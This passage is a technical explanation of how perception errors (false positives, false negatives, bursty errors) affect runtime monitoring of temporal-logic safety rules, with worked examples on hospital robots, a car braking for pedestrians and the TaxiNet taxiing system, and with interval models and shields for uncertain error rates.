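On a finite run, the verdict on "goal infinitely often", or G F goal, depends only on the last step, so only an error at that step can change it. On an endless run, suppose the robot never reaches the goal, but the detector falsely reports it at each step with independent probability α, where α is any constant above zero. From any step onwards, the probability that the next n steps contain no false report is (1 − α)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. With probability 1, there is therefore always another false report to come, and the detected trace satisfies the specification even though the true trace violates it.

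False negatives do not change the verdict in this case. If the robot visits the goal infinitely often, even a detector that misses 99% of the visits (β = 99%) still reports infinitely many of them, with probability 1. A detector with no false positives (α = 0) therefore gives the right verdict almost surely, but one with any α above zero reports success whatever the robot does. The request rule has the same weakness on endless runs, because falsely detected answers keep closing the open requests.

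With a deadline on the recurring goal, the monitor can detect some failures instead of missing them all. If the rule is "reach the goal at least once in every 100 steps", a 100-step window without a visit looks successful with probability 1 − (1 − α)^100, or 9.5% at α = 0.001.

### Propositions that help and propositions that hurt

False positives cause false alarms under the zone rule and hide failures under the goal rule. The difference comes from whether the proposition helps or hurts the rule, which is often called its polarity. A proposition *helps* a rule if making it true at more steps can never cause a violation, and *hurts* it if making it true at fewer steps can never cause one.

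Polarity is usually visible in the formula once implications such as "request → F answer" are rewritten as "¬request or F answer" and every negation is moved inwards until it stands directly in front of a proposition. Making a proposition true can then only help satisfy the formula if the proposition always appears without a negation, and can only hurt if it always appears with one. This works because making an operand of "and", "or", X, F, G, U or R true at more steps cannot change the result from true to false.

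Suppose a proposition helps, meaning that adding occurrences of it to a trace cannot break the rule. If its detector has no false positives, the detected trace may miss some occurrences but contains no extra ones. Restoring the missing occurrences cannot break the rule, so if the detected trace satisfies the rule, the true trace does too. The same holds for a proposition that hurts if its detector has no false negatives, because the detected trace can then only have extra occurrences, and deleting them cannot break the rule. A reported violation can be trusted if detectors have no false negatives for propositions that help and no false positives for propositions that hurt.

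| Rule | Helps | Hurts | "Kept" is always right if | "Violated" is always right if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the zone | – | zone | no false negatives | no false positives |
| Eventually goal | goal | – | no false positives | no false negatives |
| Out of the ward until permitted | permit | ward | no false *permit*, no missed *ward* | no missed *permit*, no false *ward* |
| Every request answered | answer | request | no false *answer*, no missed *request* | no missed *answer*, no false *request* |
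| Goal infinitely often | goal | – | no false positives | no false negatives |

Real detectors rarely have an error rate of exactly zero, but polarity still tightens the bounds. A wrong "kept" verdict requires at least one error in the dangerous direction, so the sum bound for that verdict includes only the error rates in that direction. Under the zone rule, the camera can miss a violation only if it misses at least the first step, so the probability of a missed violation is at most β times the true violation probability.

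Most classifiers have a threshold that trades one type of error for the other. A designer who mainly wants to trust clean logs should lower the threshold for *ward* and raise it for *permit*, even though both changes produce more false alarms. A single threshold chosen to minimise ε for both propositions would not account for this difference.

Some propositions can help satisfy a specification in some cases and violate it in others. One example is the rule that a brake, once applied, stays applied. If the brake truly stays on, one missed reading in the middle looks like a release. If the brake stays off, one false reading looks like an application followed by a release. Errors of either type can also hide a real release. Removing only one type of error therefore leaves both verdicts, satisfied and violated, uncertain.

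### Errors that last and errors that wear off

Once a false report of *zone* has moved the detected automaton to "violated", no later evidence can move it out, because that state is absorbing. The two automata can then agree again only if the robot really enters the zone. Under the ward rule, they can never agree again once one has reached "permitted" and the other "violated", as happens in the six-step hospital run.

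In the request automaton, any correctly detected answer leads to "settled" from both states, so the true and detected states agree again regardless of earlier errors.

A simple model covers both cases. Suppose that when the two states agree, an error separates them with probability ε in the next step. This is the worst case, in which every wrong set matters. When they differ, they come together again with probability r. If d_t is the probability that they differ after t steps, then

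d_(t+1) = d_t (1 − r) + (1 − d_t) ε.

In the long run d no longer changes. Setting both sides equal to d gives dr = (1 − d)ε, and hence

d = ε / (ε + r).

With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the states differ 4.8% of the time. Starting from agreement, the probability after t steps is

d_t = ε / (ε + r) · (1 − (1 − ε − r)^t),

which is already 4.3% after ten steps and stays at 4.8% after a thousand. If r is zero, the same formula becomes 1 − (1 − ε)^t, the product bound. The bound describes an automaton that never recovers.

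Recovery does not make errors rarer. With these numbers, the detected state diverges from the true state about nine or ten times in 1,000 steps and stays wrong for five steps on average. This is harmless if someone reads the verdict once, at the end of the day, but may not be if a door opens whenever the detected state is "settled". The recovery rate r also depends on events in the building. If recovery comes from correctly detected answers, r falls at night, when nobody asks for anything.

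### When two errors cancel

A second error can cancel the effect of the first. If a recogniser misses a request and then its answer, the detected state at the end is "settled", which is correct. If it misses only the answer, the run ends with a false alarm.

The ward formula has a similar effect. With one permission, β = 30% and an entry after 60 steps, a recogniser that never reports false permissions would cause a false alarm 30% of the time. If it also has α = 1%, the rate falls to 17%, because a "go ahead" falsely detected at another step often compensates for the missed one. But on a run without permission, these false detections would hide a violation 45% of the time.

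Under the zone rule, the camera might miss a real entry at step 300 and falsely report one at step 700. The verdict "violated" is correct, but someone who checks the footage from step 700 will see an empty corridor and may well dismiss the alarm.

Errors cancel the most in an automaton that tracks whether a button has been pressed an even or odd number of times. LTL can't express this property, but a reward machine can. One miscounted press makes the state wrong and the next makes it right again, so r equals ε and the formula for d_t becomes (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2. With ε = 0.01, the state is wrong after 100 steps with probability 43%, compared with a product bound of 63%. The probability never exceeds 50%, but a verdict that is wrong half the time contains no information.

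### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1% of a robot's 1,000-step runs truly violate the zone rule, the camera has a false-positive rate of α = 0.001 per step, and every real violation raises an alarm. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 contain a violation. About 63% of the other 9,900, or roughly 6,240 runs, end in a false alarm. Therefore, about 100 of the 6,340 alarms, or 1.6%, are correct.

The figure follows from the length of the run, even though the camera is correct at 99.9% of the steps where the zone is empty. An alarm would be right half the time only if false alarms were as rare as violations, which requires an α of about one in 100,000.

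A clean log from the same camera is far more informative. If violations last five steps, the miss rate β is 30%, and misses are independent, only about one in 40,000 runs with a clean log contains a violation. But only about 36% of runs produce a clean log. The other 64% trigger alarms, nearly all of them false, so staff will probably stop checking them.

### Recovering the true violation rate

An operator who cannot trust individual alarms may still be able to estimate how often the robot breaks the rule. Let V be the true violation probability and R the reported one. Let f be the probability of an alarm in a run that kept the rule, and g the probability of no alarm in a run that broke it. Alarms come from detected violations and from false alarms, so

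R = V (1 − g) + (1 − V) f.

Solving for V gives

V = (R − f) / (1 − f − g).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the earlier table of 1,000 hospital runs, 49 of the 980 safe runs raised an alarm, so f was 5%. The monitor missed 6 of the 20 violating runs, so g was 30%. It reported violations in 6.3% of all runs, and the formula gives (0.063 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 2%, the true rate.

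If f + g = 1, the denominator is zero. An alarm is then equally likely in safe and unsafe runs, so V can't be determined from any number of logs. This happens with the recurring goal on an endless run. For any constant α above zero, the monitor never reports a violation, so f = 0 and g = 1.

Even when the denominator, 1 − f − g, is well above zero, dividing by it enlarges the sampling error in R, and the error can then exceed V itself. With f = 63%, g = 0 and V = 1%, an operator needs about 68,000 runs to estimate V with a standard error of half a percentage point, compared with about 400 for a perfect detector. In a smaller sample, the reported rate can easily fall below f, and the formula then returns a negative probability.

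More runs do not help if f is slightly wrong. Suppose the operator computes f from α = 0.001, but the camera's real false-positive rate is 0.00103. The corrected estimate settles at 3.9%, although the true rate is still 1%. Very few detectors come with an α known to within 3%. It is safer to measure f and g directly on a sample of runs that people have checked, but those values apply only to similar runs, because a longer shift raises f and shorter violations raise g.

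### Corrupted, lost and repeated observations

All of these formulas need error rates. If the rates are unknown, we can still ask which verdicts no error could have produced. In *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) studied this question for monitors that receive data over an imperfect connection. Their examples include the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose data reach Earth out of order.

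A trace can be damaged in several ways. *Corruption* replaces the set of propositions at one step with any other set, *loss* deletes a step, *stutter* repeats one, and *out-of-order* delivery swaps two neighbouring steps. A detection error is a corruption because it makes one set wrong without changing the trace's length. A camera that drops a frame causes a loss.

A rule is *immune* to a kind of damage if the damage never changes the monitor's verdict. For immunity to wrong "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts, the monitor uses the three values of Bauer and colleagues, returning "undecided" whenever the rule could still be either satisfied or violated. A verdict is *trustworthy* if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the damaged trace, it would also have reached it on the original. A rule is immune exactly when all its verdicts are trustworthy.

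Kauffman and colleagues proved that if no single damaged step can change a rule's verdict on any trace, then no number of damaged steps can. If several changes together reverse a verdict, then making them one at a time must reverse it at some particular change. The test for a single change covers every possible trace, including the one just before that change, so the rule fails that test too.

The table applies their definitions to the five rules and lists the final verdicts that remain trustworthy.

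| Rule | Corruption | Loss | Stutter | Out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the zone | none | violated | violated | violated |
| Eventually goal | none | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Out of the ward until permitted | none | none | both | none |
| Every request answered | never decided | never decided | never decided | never decided |
| Goal infinitely often | never decided | never decided | never decided | never decided |

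Losing steps cannot create a report of *zone*, so an alarm over a lossy connection is genuine. Under the ward rule, however, losing the permission makes a lawful entry look like a violation, and losing an unlawful entry that came before a permission hides the violation. Repeated steps do not change the verdict for any of the five rules, and Kauffman and colleagues show that the same is true for every LTL formula that does not use X.

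The corruption column is the relevant one for detection errors. If a rule can produce more than one verdict, none of its verdicts is trustworthy under corruption. The proof takes two traces of the same length with different verdicts and turns one into the other a step at a time, so at some step changing a single set must change the verdict. Among common rules, the only exceptions are those such as "goal infinitely often" and "every request is answered", which no finite part of an endless run can decide. Their monitor is unaffected by errors because it always outputs "undecided", but that also makes it useless.

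The abstract's conclusion that many of the most common properties can be monitored over unreliable channels therefore depends on the results for the other three kinds of damage. The result for corruption is also a worst case that ignores probability, so it does not distinguish a camera that rarely errs from one that errs often.

The paper also gives an algorithm that tests whether a rule is immune. From every reachable state, it follows the original and the damaged reading and pairs the two resulting states, which must agree. It then extends both readings with the same further sets and merges overlapping pairs into groups. If any group contains both an accepting and a non-accepting state, the rule is not immune. The zone rule fails immediately under corruption because, from "clear", the empty set leads to "clear" and a corrupted set containing *zone* leads to "violated". It passes under stutter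 because reading a set twice leads to the same state as reading it once.

The algorithm also accepts narrower, user-defined kinds of damage. For example, a user could describe a camera that sometimes adds *zone* but never omits it. Immunity would still fail because false alarms remain possible, but a log without alarms would be trustworthy. Kauffman and colleagues left a procedure for testing single verdicts under such custom damage to future work, though polarity provides a quick sufficient test for one-sided detectors.

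Another remedy is to have the detector report its uncertainty. In Bollig's *Runtime Verification* (2026), a monitor's verdict is "true" only if the rule holds on every run that fits the observations. Taleb, Khoury and Hallé, in *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, replace an uncertain event with the set of events that might have occurred, and convert an ordinary monitor into one that remains sound on such input. In the six-step hospital run, if the recogniser could not reliably identify the nurse's words, it would supply both possibilities at step 2. The monitor would then keep both "waiting" and "permitted" as possible states. After the robot entered the ward, these would become "violated" and "permitted", and the verdict would be "undecided" instead of wrongly "satisfied".

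### EDMon and the value of counting

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, expressed these definitions as formulas of a logic called EDMon, which adds two main kinds of operator to LTL. D A means that the part of the trace sent so far guarantees A, however the run continues. For a kind of damage μ, [μ] A means that A holds after every change that μ allows, and [μ⁻] A means that A holds for every original that μ could have turned into the present trace. In both cases, A must also hold for the present trace itself, since μ may leave a trace unchanged.

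The verdict "satisfied" is then trustworthy for a rule A exactly when

D A → [μ⁻] D A

is valid, meaning true of every trace at every point. In words, if the received trace settles the rule as satisfied, then so does every trace that could have been sent. Replacing A with ¬A gives the condition for "violated". Immunity requires both formulas and the two corresponding ones with [μ] in place of [μ⁻].

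Writing the definitions this way exposed some mistakes. Kauffman and colleagues had stated that a "satisfied" verdict is trustworthy under loss exactly when the rule stays satisfied after any finite sequence of steps is inserted. Ferguson and colleagues refute one direction with the rule G p, which requires p to hold at every step. No finite part of an endless run can establish that G p is satisfied, so the "satisfied" verdict never occurs and is trivially trustworthy. Yet inserting one step without p breaks the rule. The result for corruption still holds, and they prove a version of it again in EDMon.

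They also show what a monitor can still establish if it knows the maximum number of corrupted steps. Suppose at most l steps are corrupted, and let B be any statement about a single step. If B holds at k + l or more steps of the received trace, then it truly held at k or more steps, since at most l of the reports can be false. They show further that no LTL formula giving the same guarantee is satisfied by more received traces, so counting to k + l is the most sensitive reliable test.

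For the zone rule, l + 1 reports of *zone* therefore prove a violation. A log with no such reports does not prove compliance, because the robot may still have spent up to l steps in the zone, and no stricter test of the received trace can rule this out.

The number of errors rarely has a known limit, but error rates can give one that holds with high probability. In 1,000 steps with α = 0.001 and independent errors, the camera makes five or more false reports in 0.36% of safe runs. If the monitor waits for five reports before raising the alarm, the false-alarm rate therefore drops from 63% to 0.36%. If 1% of runs contain violations, and these last long enough, about 73% of alarms are then correct, up from 1.6%. At β = 10%, the monitor misses fewer than one in 5,000 violations that last ten steps, but about 98% of those that last a single step.

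## When detected propositions steer the agent

The formulas for the five rules assume that the detector only monitors the run. If the robot acts on the detector's reports, we so far have only the bound from shared random numbers, which counts every detection error as a violation. Computing the exact probability of violation requires a model that tracks the robot's state, the true values of the propositions and the detector's reports together.

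### One Markov chain for the robot and both automata

Each state of the model has three parts: the state of the world x, the true automaton state q and the detected automaton state q̂. The world state includes the robot's position and anything else that determines the true propositions, such as whether a nurse is giving permission. One step works as follows:

1. The robot's policy chooses an action a with probability π(a | x, q̂). The policy can use the detected automaton state and the parts of x that the robot knows for certain, such as its own position, but never q.
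2. The world moves to x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a).
3. The labelling function gives the true set L(x′), which moves the true automaton from q to q′.
4. The detector reports a set m with probability C(m | L(x′)), which moves the detected automaton from q̂ to q̂′.

C is the detector's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of every possible report for each true set. Developers estimate it by running the detector on test data with known labels. For a single proposition, the four entries are α and 1 − α for steps where the proposition is false, and β and 1 − β for steps where it is true.

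The probability of moving from (x, q, q̂) to (x′, q′, q̂′) is then

Σ_a π(a | x, q̂) P(x′ | x, a) · Σ_m C(m | L(x′)),

where the second sum includes only the reports m that take q̂ to q̂′. The probability is zero if L(x′) does not take q to q′. As long as the detector's errors depend only on x′, nothing in this expression depends on earlier steps, so the triples form an ordinary Markov chain.

Let v(z) be the probability that a run starting from triple z ever breaks the rule. It is 1 if the true automaton is already in "violated" and 0 if it can no longer get there. For every other triple,

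v(z) = Σ_z′ P(z → z′) v(z′).

This gives one linear equation per triple, and programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, solve the system. To find the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps, they start with 1 for the triples in "violated" and 0 for the rest, then apply the equations once per step.

With 500 world states and the three-state ward automaton, the chain has at most 500 × 3 × 3 = 4,500 triples. We can also compute the reported violation probability from the triples in which q̂ is "violated", and the probability of a verdict error from those in which the two automata give different verdicts.

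### Entering the ward too early

For the ward rule, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the robot waits at the ward door and enters at the step after its recogniser first reports permission. At each step, someone gives permission with probability p, and the recogniser always reports it. At a step without permission, the recogniser falsely reports one with probability α. While both automata are in "waiting", a step has three possible outcomes:

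- With probability p, someone gives permission. Both automata move to "permitted", and the robot enters lawfully.
- With probability (1 − p)α, the recogniser makes a false report. Only the detected automaton moves to "permitted", and the robot breaks the rule at the next step.
- With probability (1 − p)(1 − α), nothing happens and the robot keeps waiting.

The equation for v is therefore

v = (1 − p)α + (1 − p)(1 − α)v,

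and solving it gives

v = (1 − p)α / (p + (1 − p)α).

For p = 0.01 and α = 0.001, this is 0.00099 / 0.01099, or 9%. The recogniser is right at 99.9% of the steps without permission, yet about one entry in eleven is unlawful. Permission takes 100 steps on average, so the earlier bound based on the expected time to a decision gives 10%, close to the exact value.

The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of α to p. If staff give permission a tenth as often, the probability of early entry rises to 50% with the same recogniser. If nobody ever gives permission, a robot that waits long enough is certain to enter. Keeping the probability below 1% at p = 0.01 requires an α of about one in 10,000.

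Missed permissions do not change this figure. If the recogniser misses a real permission, the true automaton has still moved to "permitted", so a later entry is lawful even if a false report prompts it. The false-negative rate β only lengthens the wait for a report. With β = 30%, and with staff giving permission at each step independently of earlier steps, the average wait rises from 91 steps to 125.

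An auditor cannot use such a robot's log to check whether it followed the rule. The robot enters only when the detected state is "permitted", so the reported violation probability is zero while the true one is 9%. The formula for recovering the true rate from the reported one fails here because f = 0 and g = 1 make its denominator zero. The auditor would need a separate source, such as a staff record of when permission was given.

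### A car, a pedestrian and a confusion matrix

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, introduced the method of building the Markov chain from a confusion matrix. Their example is a car on a road of 65 cells. Cell 57 has a pedestrian, some other object or nothing beside it. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. In either case, it must not stop in an earlier cell.

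At every step, a classifier labels whatever is beside the road, and the car's controller treats the label as true. If the label is "pedestrian", the car uses a controller designed to stop in cell 56. If it is "object", the car slows to a speed of 1, and if it is "empty", the car accelerates to its top speed. The speed can change by at most one unit per step. For each position, speed and possible label, the algorithm finds where the controller sends the car and adds the probability of that label to the matching transition. The car's position and speed and the true class are enough to check whether the car follows the rules, so the chain needs no separate automaton states.

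Their main confusion matrix describes a poor classifier:

| Label | True pedestrian | True object | Truly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The car's speed determines how much these errors matter. At a top speed of 1, the car can stop within one step, so only the label at the last step counts. It stops for a pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 67%. A car that starts at speed 10 covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells while braking, which takes it from cell 1 exactly to cell 56, so it has to slow down at every one of ten steps. At the first nine steps, the labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it brake, but at the last only "pedestrian" does. The probability of a correct stop is

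(12/15)⁹ · (10/15) ≈ 0.0895,

or about 9% (the online text of the paper has 0.895, with the decimal point one place off). Mistaking a pedestrian for an object is harmless nine times out of ten here, because both labels lead to the same action.

This car is vulnerable because it chooses its action again at every step and has no distance to spare. If it began an emergency stop at the first report of a pedestrian and never cancelled it, one correct label in time would prevent a violation. More observations of the pedestrian would then make a violation less likely, as with the camera that has to detect only one step of a visit to the patient zone.

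Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall, the share of real pedestrians that it labels as pedestrians, and its precision, the share of its pedestrian labels that are correct. Developers of driving systems often prioritize recall for safety. In the simulations, higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when there was none, which breaks the other rule.

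At a top speed of 1, their formulas show that if recall rises from 90% to 99% while precision falls from 90% to 60%, the probability of stopping for a pedestrian rises from 90% to 99%, but the probability of stopping for a mere object rises from 5% to 33%. No choice of threshold is best for both rules. The temporal-logic formulas don't specify how many needless stops one avoided accident is worth, so someone has to decide.

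### Steering an aeroplane along a taxiway

The car example used an invented confusion matrix. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. The two rules are that the plane must never be more than 8 metres from the line and that its heading must never be more than 35 degrees off.

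The researchers divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three (left, straight and right), and built the confusion matrices from 11,108 labelled images. TaxiNet put the plane in the correct distance range for 62% of them and in the correct heading range for 70%. Its errors were very uneven:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
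| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The paper shows its violation probabilities only as curves, but the full model it includes makes the first steps easy to follow. The plane starts on the centre line and heads straight. The controller wrongly turns it right with probability 26.6%, mostly because TaxiNet estimates the heading as left. The plane is then to the right of the line and heading right, and a second right turn would break the heading rule. The controller makes that turn with probability 3.7%, almost always because TaxiNet estimates that the plane is on the centre line and heading left. Multiplying the two gives a violation probability of about 1% after two decisions. The mirror-image sequence to the left contributes almost nothing, because TaxiNet hardly ever mistakes a left heading for a right one.

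Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a guard that rejects suspicious images. It uses conditions on neuron activity in the network that the researchers had extracted from other test images on which TaxiNet made large errors. If an image meets one of these conditions, the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82% of the images, and heading accuracy on those rose from 70% to 76%.

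The same two-decision calculation now gives about 0.43%, less than half the earlier figure, even though the gain in overall accuracy looks modest. The entry that matters most, a right heading estimated as left, fell from 10.7% to 4.8%, which overall accuracy alone does not show.

For simplicity, the model treats errors in distance and heading as independent. It also draws a new error at every step, even though consecutive images of a taxiway are nearly identical. Either choice could raise or lower the result.

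*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), by several of the same researchers, analyzes the system without error rates. It first confirms that the controller never breaks either rule if every estimate is correct, so all violations in the model come from perception. It then computes which wrong estimates are safe in each situation. Three distance ranges and three headings give nine possible estimates. If the plane is right of the line and heading right, three of them make the controller turn left as it should, and the other six lead to an immediate violation. If the plane is on the line and heading straight, the estimate "left of the line and heading right" is wrong about both position and heading but harmless, because the controller still goes straight.

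These lists give developers a better target than overall accuracy, since a network only has to avoid the dangerous estimates. The method can also produce a run-time monitor that uses only the estimates as input. For a version with 303 possible estimates, the monitor had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

### When the error rates are themselves uncertain

Every entry in these matrices came from counting errors in a finite test, and a small change in a rate can change the result a lot. Suppose the hospital tests its speech recogniser on 1,000 independent steps at which no permission was given, and the recogniser falsely reports permission once. This gives an estimate of α = 0.001 and the 9% probability of an early entry, but a recogniser with a much higher or lower error rate could easily have made exactly one false report in the same test.

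A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Most work on this problem uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the error rates that remain plausible given the test result. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the error rate at which only 2.5% of tests would produce as few errors as were observed, and the lower limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would produce as many. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, for any true rate and any sample size. One error in 1,000 gives an interval from 0.0025% to 0.56%. With p = 0.01, the probability of an early entry could then be between 0.25% and 36%.

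For a test without any errors, the upper limit has a simple formula. If the true rate were u, a detector would pass n independent samples without an error with probability (1 − u)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below u, we need this to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − u) ≈ 3/u.

The number of samples needed is therefore about 3 divided by the rate we want to certify. The last column of the table covers the case where the detector has to pass in 50 separate situations and the 95% confidence must hold for all of them together.

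| Error rate to certify | Error-free samples, one situation | Error-free samples in each of 50 situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 0.0001% | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

Keeping the general bound to 1% over 10,000 steps required an ε of one in a million. Certifying that ε takes about three million error-free samples, or nearly five weeks of testing at one sample per second. Samples of rare propositions take longer to collect. If *permit* holds at one step in 500, collecting 2,995 samples for its false-negative rate takes about 1.5 million steps of ordinary operation, unless staff stage the permissions.

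The detector's true error rate also has to be considerably lower than the limit being certified. A detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 2,995 samples. Certification is still possible after one error, but it requires about 4,700 samples in total.

Certifying each situation separately takes a lot of work, but an average over all of them can be badly misleading. Suppose the recogniser has an α of 0.05% in a quiet corridor and 0.5% beside the nurses' station. If one test recording in nine comes from the station, the average is 0.1%, and the formula again gives a 9% probability of entering too early. The actual probability is 4.7% for a robot that waits in the quiet corridor and 33% for one that waits at the station.

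In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) distinguish two kinds of change that can make an error rate out of date. A new policy takes the robot to different places, which changes its average error rate but not the rate in each place, so rates measured separately for each place remain valid. A change in the places themselves, such as new lighting, changes those rates too, and rearranging the old data cannot correct them.

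### Interval models

Researchers carry this uncertainty through the calculation by replacing the Markov chain with an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability. A model checker then searches within these limits for the values that make a violation most likely. The probabilities leaving each state must still add up to 1.

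For one state, the worst case is easy to find. Suppose the next state is "violated" with a probability between 0 and 0.01, the ward door with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, or the corridor with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. A violation later follows with probability 0.2 from the door and 0.05 from the corridor. The lower limits add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. The worst case gives as much as possible to the most dangerous states first: 0.01 to "violated", 0.2 to the door and the remaining 0.09 to the corridor. The violation probability is then

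0.01 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.69 · 0.05 = 10.45%.

The model checker repeats this for all states until the numbers settle.

The result is an upper bound on the true violation probability, provided that every interval contains the true rate. If there are 50 intervals and each misses the true rate with probability 0.1%, then by the sum bound the probability that any of them misses is at most 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that a run breaks the rule with probability at most, say, 10%. The 10% applies to each run, while the 95% depends only on the test data, so running the robot more often does not change it.

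This caution also requires more computation. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues computed violation probabilities without confidence intervals over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. To add the intervals, they used a tool that derives one algebraic formula for the whole model, and it couldn't get past four steps within two hours. Interval models avoid that formula by working through the states one at a time.

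### Braking for a parked car

A camera's error rate usually varies continuously, but an interval model needs a finite number of states. If we divide the distance to an obstacle into 5-metre ranges, a detector may recognise it more often at the near end of a range than at the far end. A confidence interval for the range then covers only the average error rate over the test images, which may understate the error rate at some distances in that range.

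Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, dealt with this by widening each interval. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the states of the system into ranges.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each range. If the whole result should hold with confidence 1 − η and there are k ranges, each interval gets a confidence of 1 − η/k.
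3. Fit a smooth curve, a logistic regression, to all the detection data. Measure how much the curve rises or falls within each range, and extend the interval by that amount in both directions.

Narrow ranges contain fewer test images, so their confidence intervals are wider, while wide ranges need more widening in the third step. The best width is in between and depends on the amount of data.

Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the method is conservative, meaning that with confidence 1 − η, the true probability of satisfying a safety rule lies between the lowest and highest values that the interval model allows. The theorem requires that the model of the controller and the vehicle's motion include everything the real system can do, and that the widening be at least as large as the real variation in detection probability within each range. Engineers can check the first condition with established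 techniques, but they rely on the fitted curve for the second. Cleaveland and colleagues leave for future work the question of when that curve is good enough.

The method was tested on automatic emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. The vehicle had to stay more than 5 metres from a parked Toyota Prius, and its controller could brake only at steps where a version of the image-recognition network YOLO11 detected the Prius. The network's error rates were estimated from 500 drives towards the Prius at 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 labelled detections. In 500 further runs with the braking system, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the vehicle crashed 330 times.

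The braking system's 66% crash rate makes it a good test, because a useful model has to predict failures. At every range width tested, the interval model's safety interval contained the whole 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate, 62% to 70%. A model that used the observed detection frequencies without confidence intervals missed the true value at every width. The version with confidence intervals but without the third step worked only for narrow ranges.

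Using the logistic curve alone also failed for narrow ranges in CARLA, although it had been almost perfect in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, the researchers had generated the detections from a logistic curve, with a detection probability of 18% at 50 metres and 95% at 5 metres, so the fitted curve was bound to have the right shape.

The agreement in CARLA supports the method but leaves some of its assumptions untested. The detection data come from a car moving at 6 metres per second and the crash data from one that started at 20, so the model works only to the extent that detection depends on distance and not on speed, as it apparently did in this simulator. The confidence intervals also treat the 181,000 images as independent, although they come from only 500 approaches to the same car. If each approach adds only one independent sample per 5-metre range, each range has 500 samples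 instead of about 4,400, and its intervals should be roughly three times as wide. Wide safety margins elsewhere in the model may have hidden this.

### Blocking actions that might be unsafe

Interval models can also help an agent choose its actions. Scarbro and Mangal built a *shield*, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it might be unsafe. Their shield tracks where the agent could be, given its observations and all error rates within the confidence intervals, and allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability in the worst case.

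The guarantee shrinks with the number of steps, as the product bound does. If every allowed action is safe with probability at least 95%, the agent stays safe for 20 steps with probability at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Results on a TaxiNet model were better than this minimum but still far from safe. Over 20 steps, the plane broke a rule in 25.5% of runs, and in another 21.5% it got stuck because the shield blocked every possible action. With a simpler shield that treated the estimated rates as exact, the plane broke a rule in 35.5% of runs and got stuck in 15.5%. Allowing for uncertain rates therefore prevented some violations but also left the plane stuck more often.

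These results are for the settings with the fewest violations. When Scarbro and Mangal chose the settings with the most successful runs, the simpler shield or an approximation that needs less computation usually did better than the cautious shield. On a harder task with 344 states, the full method was too slow to use.

### A new environment

All of these guarantees apply only under the conditions in which the test data were collected. In the hospital, a new floor polish or a change of uniform could move an error rate outside its interval without changing the calculated result.

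In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure how far an old guarantee still applies in a new environment. They collect labelled data there and use it to compute a probability distribution over the new error rates. The share of this distribution that lies within the old intervals is the probability that the old model still holds. If the model holds, its bound on violations also holds.

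In the researchers' simulated test, an agent had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, but random noise affected its observations of the target's position. The interval model guaranteed at least a 58% probability of success, and the agent succeeded every time in the original environment. The researchers then shifted all the position estimates by a constant amount. The success rate fell to 50.5% at the smallest shift they reported and 2.5% at the largest, so the old guarantee was false in every shifted environment. The check gave the old model a probability of zero in all of them, compared with 65% to 78% in the unchanged environment.

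The separation is clear, but the researchers left out smaller shifts, for which they could not establish whether the old model still applied. An operator would most need the check in those cases. The figures are also medians over all the regions of the agent's surroundings, chosen because regions with little data produced very low values. Up to half of the regions could therefore have low values even when the median is high, and a robot that waits all day at one ward door could spend nearly all its time in one of them.

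## Detection errors that persist from step to step

Interval models allow for uncertain error rates, but the detector's errors are still independent from step to step. Errors in real detectors rarely are. If a reflection on the floor makes the robot's camera report *zone*, the reflection is usually still there a second later.

Errors are *independent* if an error at one step doesn't change the probability of an error at any other. They are *bursty* if an error makes another more likely at the next step, so that errors come in streaks that eventually end. They are *frozen* if one cause, such as a cupboard in front of the camera, makes the detector wrong for the whole run or the whole event. Because α and β are averages over steps, all three kinds of error can have the same rates, and a test on shuffled images cannot distinguish them.

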